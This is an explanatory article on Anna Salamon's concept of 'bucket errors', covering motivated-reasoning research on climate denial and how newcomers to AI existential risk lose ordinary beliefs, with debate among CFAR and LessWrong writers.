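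It is less clear that the respondents' private beliefs changed. Someone who opposes a carbon tax and sees the survey as a kind of vote has a reason to play down the problem, whatever they believe. The link between the problem and the tax may also be partly real, because a public that accepts the problem is more likely to accept the tax. One of Salamon's readers raised this complication about statistics on social groups. People readily confuse "is this figure accurate?" with "does it justify discrimination?", and the reader thought someone who had separated the two questions might still have an ethical reason not to publicize the figure, since others could misuse it. The feared consequence can therefore become real if enough people make the bucket error.

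Loyalty to a group could also explain the results. A Republican who accepts the usual account of climate change may lose standing among other Republicans, much as the commenter who left his religion lost his friends. To Republicans, the issue sounds more like their own party's when the proposed solution is free-market technology rather than taxes and regulation. So a theory about protecting group identity also predicts a jump from 22% to 55%. Campbell disagreed, telling VICE News that the effect came from personal ideology and was "not about being a part of a group".

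Newer experiments by the same researchers and a colleague point to a larger role for party rivalry. In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) paired issues on which liberals and conservatives didn't differ with solutions that suited one side. In four experiments, the two sides then disagreed about how much the issues mattered. This seems to be partly because people believe one party can gain only at the other's expense.

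People in these experiments also exaggerated a problem when they liked its solution. This could happen if they kept the two questions in one bucket, so that a favorable answer to one became a favorable answer to the other. A need to protect themselves from a false conclusion doesn't explain it, because a solution they like poses no threat. But ordinary wishful thinking would also produce both effects, and Kafka and colleagues measured how important people considered an issue, which is different from whether they denied a plain fact.

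In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) tested about 4,000 US adults and, contrary to their own hypotheses, found no evidence that motivated reasoning helps to explain climate change denial. The study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. The result is a reason not to assume that people who reject a scientific finding are protecting something, though it doesn't overturn the work on solutions, which the study didn't try to replicate.

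### An experiment that could tell

To test the bucket model, researchers would need to vary the real consequence and the mistaken link separately. Suppose writing students take a spelling test and can then choose whether to see their score. The researchers tell half of them that anyone who sees a low score must take a tedious three-hour class, and tell the other half that the class is optional. Weeks earlier, they asked all the students how much poor spelling hurts a person's chances of becoming a writer. They also know from past students how much it actually hurts them.

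Before choosing, a third of the students write down questions that a low score wouldn't settle, such as whether they can tell a good story. Another third affirm their self-worth by writing about something they value. The rest describe their journey to campus. The competing explanations predict different results for these groups.

- If students avoid their scores because of bucket errors, separating the questions should make them more willing to look. It should help mainly those who had overestimated the importance of spelling, and it should work better than affirmation.
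- If they want to escape bad feelings, affirmation should work at least as well, whatever they had believed about spelling.
- If they want to escape a real cost, they should avoid their scores mainly when the class is compulsory, and neither writing exercise should make much difference.

Spelling also has the advantage that no political party has a position on it, which keeps group loyalty mostly out of the way.

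If the students consented in advance, the researchers could also test whether flinching protects anyone. They would show the score to a random half of the students who preferred not to see it, and a week later ask everyone how well they spell and whether they still hope to write. If Salamon is right, students who had overestimated the importance of spelling should, after seeing a low score, judge their spelling more accurately but their prospects as writers less accurately.

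None of this would show how many everyday flinches fit the model. To estimate that, researchers could message people at random times over several weeks and ask what they had just avoided finding out and what they thought would follow if they knew. The researchers could then persuade some of them to find out, and check whether what they expected happened.

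## How has the idea been used in thinking about AI risk?

Salamon had been working on the dangers of AI for eight years when she wrote about bucket errors, and two of her examples concern large-scale dangers like these. In the first, Eleanore believes there is no important existential risk, meaning nothing that threatens to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. She is reluctant to check whether she's right because the answer might take over her whole life. The second is Salamon's own worry that she would have to rethink all her plans if AI timelines are near, meaning that AI could soon become powerful enough to transform the world.

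Someone with that worry has put several questions in one bucket.

- How soon might AI become that powerful?
- How dangerous would it be? A powerful system could arrive next year and be safe, or arrive in thirty years and kill everyone.
- What can I do about it? This depends on the person's skills, and on whether anyone knows what would help.
- What do I owe other people? No forecast can answer this.
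- May I rest? Even someone who owes a great deal of work needs sleep to do it.

A student who becomes convinced that dangerous AI is five years away has a good reason to reconsider an eight-year degree. But the student can believe this and still keep the degree, the free weekends and the plan to have children, if those still look like good choices.

Eleanore's fear is harder to dismiss because it is a prediction about herself. She may be right about what would follow, as may the students who declined a risk estimate that could commit them to an unpleasant examination.

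### Is Bryce wrong?

CFAR's handbook has a more combative example. Bryce is a college student interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and is wondering how to balance personal satisfaction and impact after graduation. Bryce's friend Courtney has been reading about existential risk and keeps bringing it up. Bryce shuts Courtney down, loudly insisting that the topic is a "Pascal's mugging" and that they would only go around in circles with unfalsifiable hypotheticals. In a Pascal's mugging, someone demands a sacrifice by invoking stakes so large that even a tiny chance of them seems to justify it.

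The handbook leaves readers to work out which questions Bryce has combined. Given the worry about life after graduation, they are probably "is existential risk worth taking seriously?" and "must I give up the life I was planning?"

Even if that is right, Bryce's objection could be sound, since people can seize on a good argument because they are afraid. But Salamon observes in *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025) that many top researchers and industry leaders put the chance that building AI will cause human extinction at 10% or more. If they are anywhere near right, the chance of disaster isn't minuscule. Bryce could reply that one more graduate has only a minuscule chance of preventing the disaster, which is a better objection. To answer it, Courtney would have to say what a graduate could usefully do, and explaining bucket errors wouldn't help.

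### Is it still okay to buy hot cocoa?

In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, a LessWrong post about how CFAR's teaching had developed, Salamon (2020) gives the fullest account of what happens to people who do take AI risk seriously. Over twelve years she had talked with a few hundred people who were coming to believe that AI might radically transform or end human life. She guessed that this change in belief is often even more disruptive than losing a childhood religion.

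Someone who stops believing in God may be unsure for a while whether it's worth getting out of bed in the morning, or whether it's okay to care about friends. Most atheists think the answer to both is yes. But the new atheist learned these things as part of the religion and now has to find other reasons for them. This takes work, partly because some things do change if God doesn't exist, and the person has to find out which.

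Salamon saw newcomers to AI risk lose equally ordinary beliefs. Someone who used to buy hot cocoa occasionally now wondered whether to agonize over every cup, and whether buying one meant they didn't care. Another person went to the beach with friends because avoiding burnout was on their to-do list, but couldn't enjoy it and heard the friends' conversation as meaningless noise. People who had studied math or history for fun felt they should study only what others had labeled relevant to AI.

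Some people thinking about AI risk began to doubt that honesty mattered when the stakes were so high. Salamon thought that many of the reasons for honesty apply even more strongly when the stakes are high, but that the reasons people had learned as children didn't carry over to this new setting. Others concluded that AI risk was too important to trust their own judgment, so they should pick someone at an organization like MIRI and assume that this person knew more about their careers than they did. They had treated the importance of AI risk as if it determined who knew best what they should do.

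CFAR tried to help people who were new to AI risk. Salamon believed they benefited from talking to others who had been through the same thing, learning what bucket errors often look like in newcomers, and hearing why hobbies and honesty still matter. She called the help partial, and her evidence for it was that participants sometimes said they had benefited.

Many people had also told Salamon that they avoided thinking about AI risk in case it destabilized them. Many later said they had found things at CFAR that gave them the confidence to try, and they did. But at least one told her afterward that they had been wrong to lower their estimate of the risk to themselves. Salamon doesn't say what happened to this person or which techniques they had used. In her own procedure, a person goes ahead once the information is no longer aversive. The case is still a warning about that procedure, because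 losing the aversion shows only that the person has stopped expecting harm.

### Defenses that were doing something

Salamon suspected that some of the disorientation came from the way people had been helped to think about AI. People come to the subject with rules of thumb, which she calls an epistemic immune system, that protect them from nonsense and rash decisions. They reject claims that sound absurd, say "I don't know" when they lack respectable evidence, and keep strange beliefs from affecting the rest of their lives. These habits make it harder to think about AI risk, and Yudkowsky tries to weaken them in his essays on LessWrong.

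CFAR's workshops sometimes weakened other defenses. Participants learned to question their feelings of distaste and became more willing to ignore them. Many had arrived saying things like "I know it's not rational, but I also like to" do various things. This habit kept any one goal from displacing the others, but the workshops encouraged them to make their goals more consistent.

These changes can lead people to accurate beliefs, but they also make some kinds of false claims harder to detect. For example, someone who learns to ignore a sense of absurdity to consider AI risk also loses some protection against cult recruiters.

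Compartmentalizing is a crude way of keeping separate buckets. A person who half believes that AI may end the world, but still goes dancing on Saturday, has kept "is this true?" separate from "how should I live?" Teaching this person to be consistent could merge the two questions, which is the error that CFAR's class on buckets is meant to correct.

One reader objected to disabling such defenses even when they block accurate beliefs. The reader argued that everyone thinks their own beliefs are accurate, so this is like letting the police search without a warrant as long as the suspect is guilty. Another reader, James Payor, thought a helper might be able to learn something important from a person's resistance about how that person thinks and stays steady, which a helper who only wants to get past the resistance will miss.

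Salamon herself found such cases confusing. For example, a person's reasoning might lead to very weird conclusions, and a feeling of "this freaks me out" might make them stop. Removing the feeling would let them follow the argument, but they might then miss whatever it was alerting them to.

Rose Hadshar gave an example from her own life. Her partner's arguments for effective altruism had left her with a choice between admitting defeat and saying that she didn't care if more children died of malaria. She admitted defeat and took a job she really didn't like. It hadn't occurred to her that she could say she still wasn't happy with the argument, didn't know why, and wouldn't change her mind yet. Reading D. H. Lawrence's *Women in Love* eventually released her, because it filled her with a sense that life was too short to be miserable. She later returned to similar work by choice. Salamon's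 2016 procedure ends with taking in the information, whereas Hadshar needed permission to leave her reluctance unexplained for a while.

The people helping others past a flinch may also have a stake in the result. In CFAR's year-end update for 2025, Salamon recalls that during the years of the old workshops she was scared about AI risk "all the time" and rated guests largely by whether they might do good work on AI safety, give money or spread the culture. Most of CFAR's donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. A teacher in that position could easily think a guest was confused when the guest had a good reason for flinching. Salamon now aims to put effort into influencing people only when she can put equal effort into hearing them.

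### Old guilt or new faith?

Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong writer, had experienced most of the disruptions Salamon described, but he traced them to older feelings of obligation, guilt and worthlessness. More than once, a severely depressed friend had clung to him for help, and he had reasoned in the same way, asking what right he had to rest when someone else was so much worse off. In his account, parts of his mind already believed he was worthless, and the ideas he met on LessWrong gave those parts more evidence and removed his defenses against them. It helped to reject the more extreme forms of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, but his problems cleared up more thoroughly only when he dealt with the feelings themselves.

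If Sotala is right, separating "is AI dangerous?" from "may I rest?" will bring some people only brief relief, because they will start to feel guilty about the next cause. He also suspected that people who feel this way are especially drawn to LessWrong's ideas, which seem to offer them a way to redeem themselves. In that case, the few hundred people Salamon talked to would be a poor guide to how others might react.

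Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and rationality, thought Salamon had her comparison with religion backwards. He thought learning about AI risk can feel like acquiring a religion rather than losing one, though he didn't mean that AI risk is a religion. Doubting whether one could justify a hot cocoa would be less odd in a new believer than in someone who had just stopped believing in God, he argued, because everything else now seems trivial and worth sacrificing to the new believer.

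The two comparisons suggest different kinds of help. If newcomers have lost their reason for resting, they need to find another. If they still have the reason but a bigger concern has overridden it, they need some limit on how much they give up for that concern.

Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, sided with Salamon. To him, it felt like losing faith that civilization would keep things okay. As a student, he would meet a friend, list ten or fifteen possible topics and try to rank them by usefulness, which put many people off. He thought such problems were temporary and that his life had become much better overall. The problems eased as he came to trust his own thinking and realized that his career didn't depend on his grades.

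Sotala and Pace may both be right about themselves, but they were still in the community when they looked back, and people who fared worse and left are less likely to have replied to Salamon's post.

A convert also has something new to protect. Another reader suspected that AI safety researchers outside the main institutions underrate the field's ability to solve the problem without them, because their work would mean less if the field could. The reader expected insiders to have the opposite bias. So Courtney could flinch from evidence that the danger is small, as Bryce does from evidence that it is large.

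### What to give up in an emergency

People often told Salamon that they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI risk was an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) separates the question of how much is at stake from the question of what to give up, though she doesn't mention buckets.

One is how long the emergency will last. If someone has five hours to deal with a problem, skipping sleep may make sense. If they have a year, they'll probably get more done by sleeping as usual tonight.

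The other is whether anyone knows what to do. A homeowner who will lose the house without the next mortgage payment knows exactly what would help, and may be right to work long hours at a mind-numbing job. Salamon thought nobody had such a clear picture of how to make AI safe. In that situation, general strengths such as friendships, wide reading and practical skills are more likely to help than whatever a person would gain by sacrificing them.

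She wouldn't have been too surprised if the period of highest risk were only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. But her conclusion depended more on the lack of a clear picture than on the timing, so someone who now expects the danger sooner still has to explain what burning out would achieve.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was one of two readers who pushed back on *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* He pointed out that some people are good enough to hire if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. For such a person, trying to work the longer hours might be the best option, even at the risk of burning out and leaving the field for good. Salamon agreed that the longer hours would probably produce more if safety depended on one engineering project lasting a year or two, but she didn't think it did.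 She thought the field was still confused and needed people who would notice when their work had stopped making sense.

Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, liked the post but worried about treating AI and daily life as separate. Parents who save for a child's college want the child to live long enough to go, so they already have a reason to care whether AI kills everyone first.

Salamon agreed that there was only one world, but answered with a painful example. In about 2016, the year of her post on bucket errors, she really wanted to try to have a child. She decided that she probably shouldn't, because timelines might be short and she could contribute to AI safety. She questioned her reluctance with every technique she knew, and asked people near her who seemed likely to have insight. The part of her that wanted a child seemed to accept waiting, and most of the people she asked, then and a few years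 later, thought she was fine. But she ended up in what she called "a sort of bleached out depression", and found it hard to care about anything.

This is one person's memory, and Salamon says the connection was very hard to see directly. But few people had more practice at this kind of introspection than she did, and she had concluded from it that nothing was wrong.

### When the feared consequence might happen

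Salamon discussed people's reluctance again in *Ethical Design Patterns*, this time about policy. She cares about the rule that if most experts think something has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone, companies probably shouldn't be allowed to build it. Yet even she struggles to support it without "a bunch of 'wait, but …'". She guesses that people hesitate because they fear the rule will gain momentum and damage something else they value, such as technological progress or freedom from government control.

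She doesn't call this a bucket error, but it resembles the Republicans' response to global warming when the proposed solution was taxes or regulation. Her remedy is a "bridging" rule that lets people honor both concerns. For example, campaigners against drunk driving needed an answer to "how else can we get home?", and the designated driver was one.

However, a government with the power to stop AI companies might abuse it. Salamon accepts this, and warns that a safety movement which ignores the risk of abuse will make totalitarianism more likely. Telling opponents that "is AI dangerous?" and "should governments have more power?" are separate questions won't reassure them if every proposal for dealing with AI's dangers gives governments more power. They would have a better reason to stop hesitating if a proposal itself limited what a government could do.
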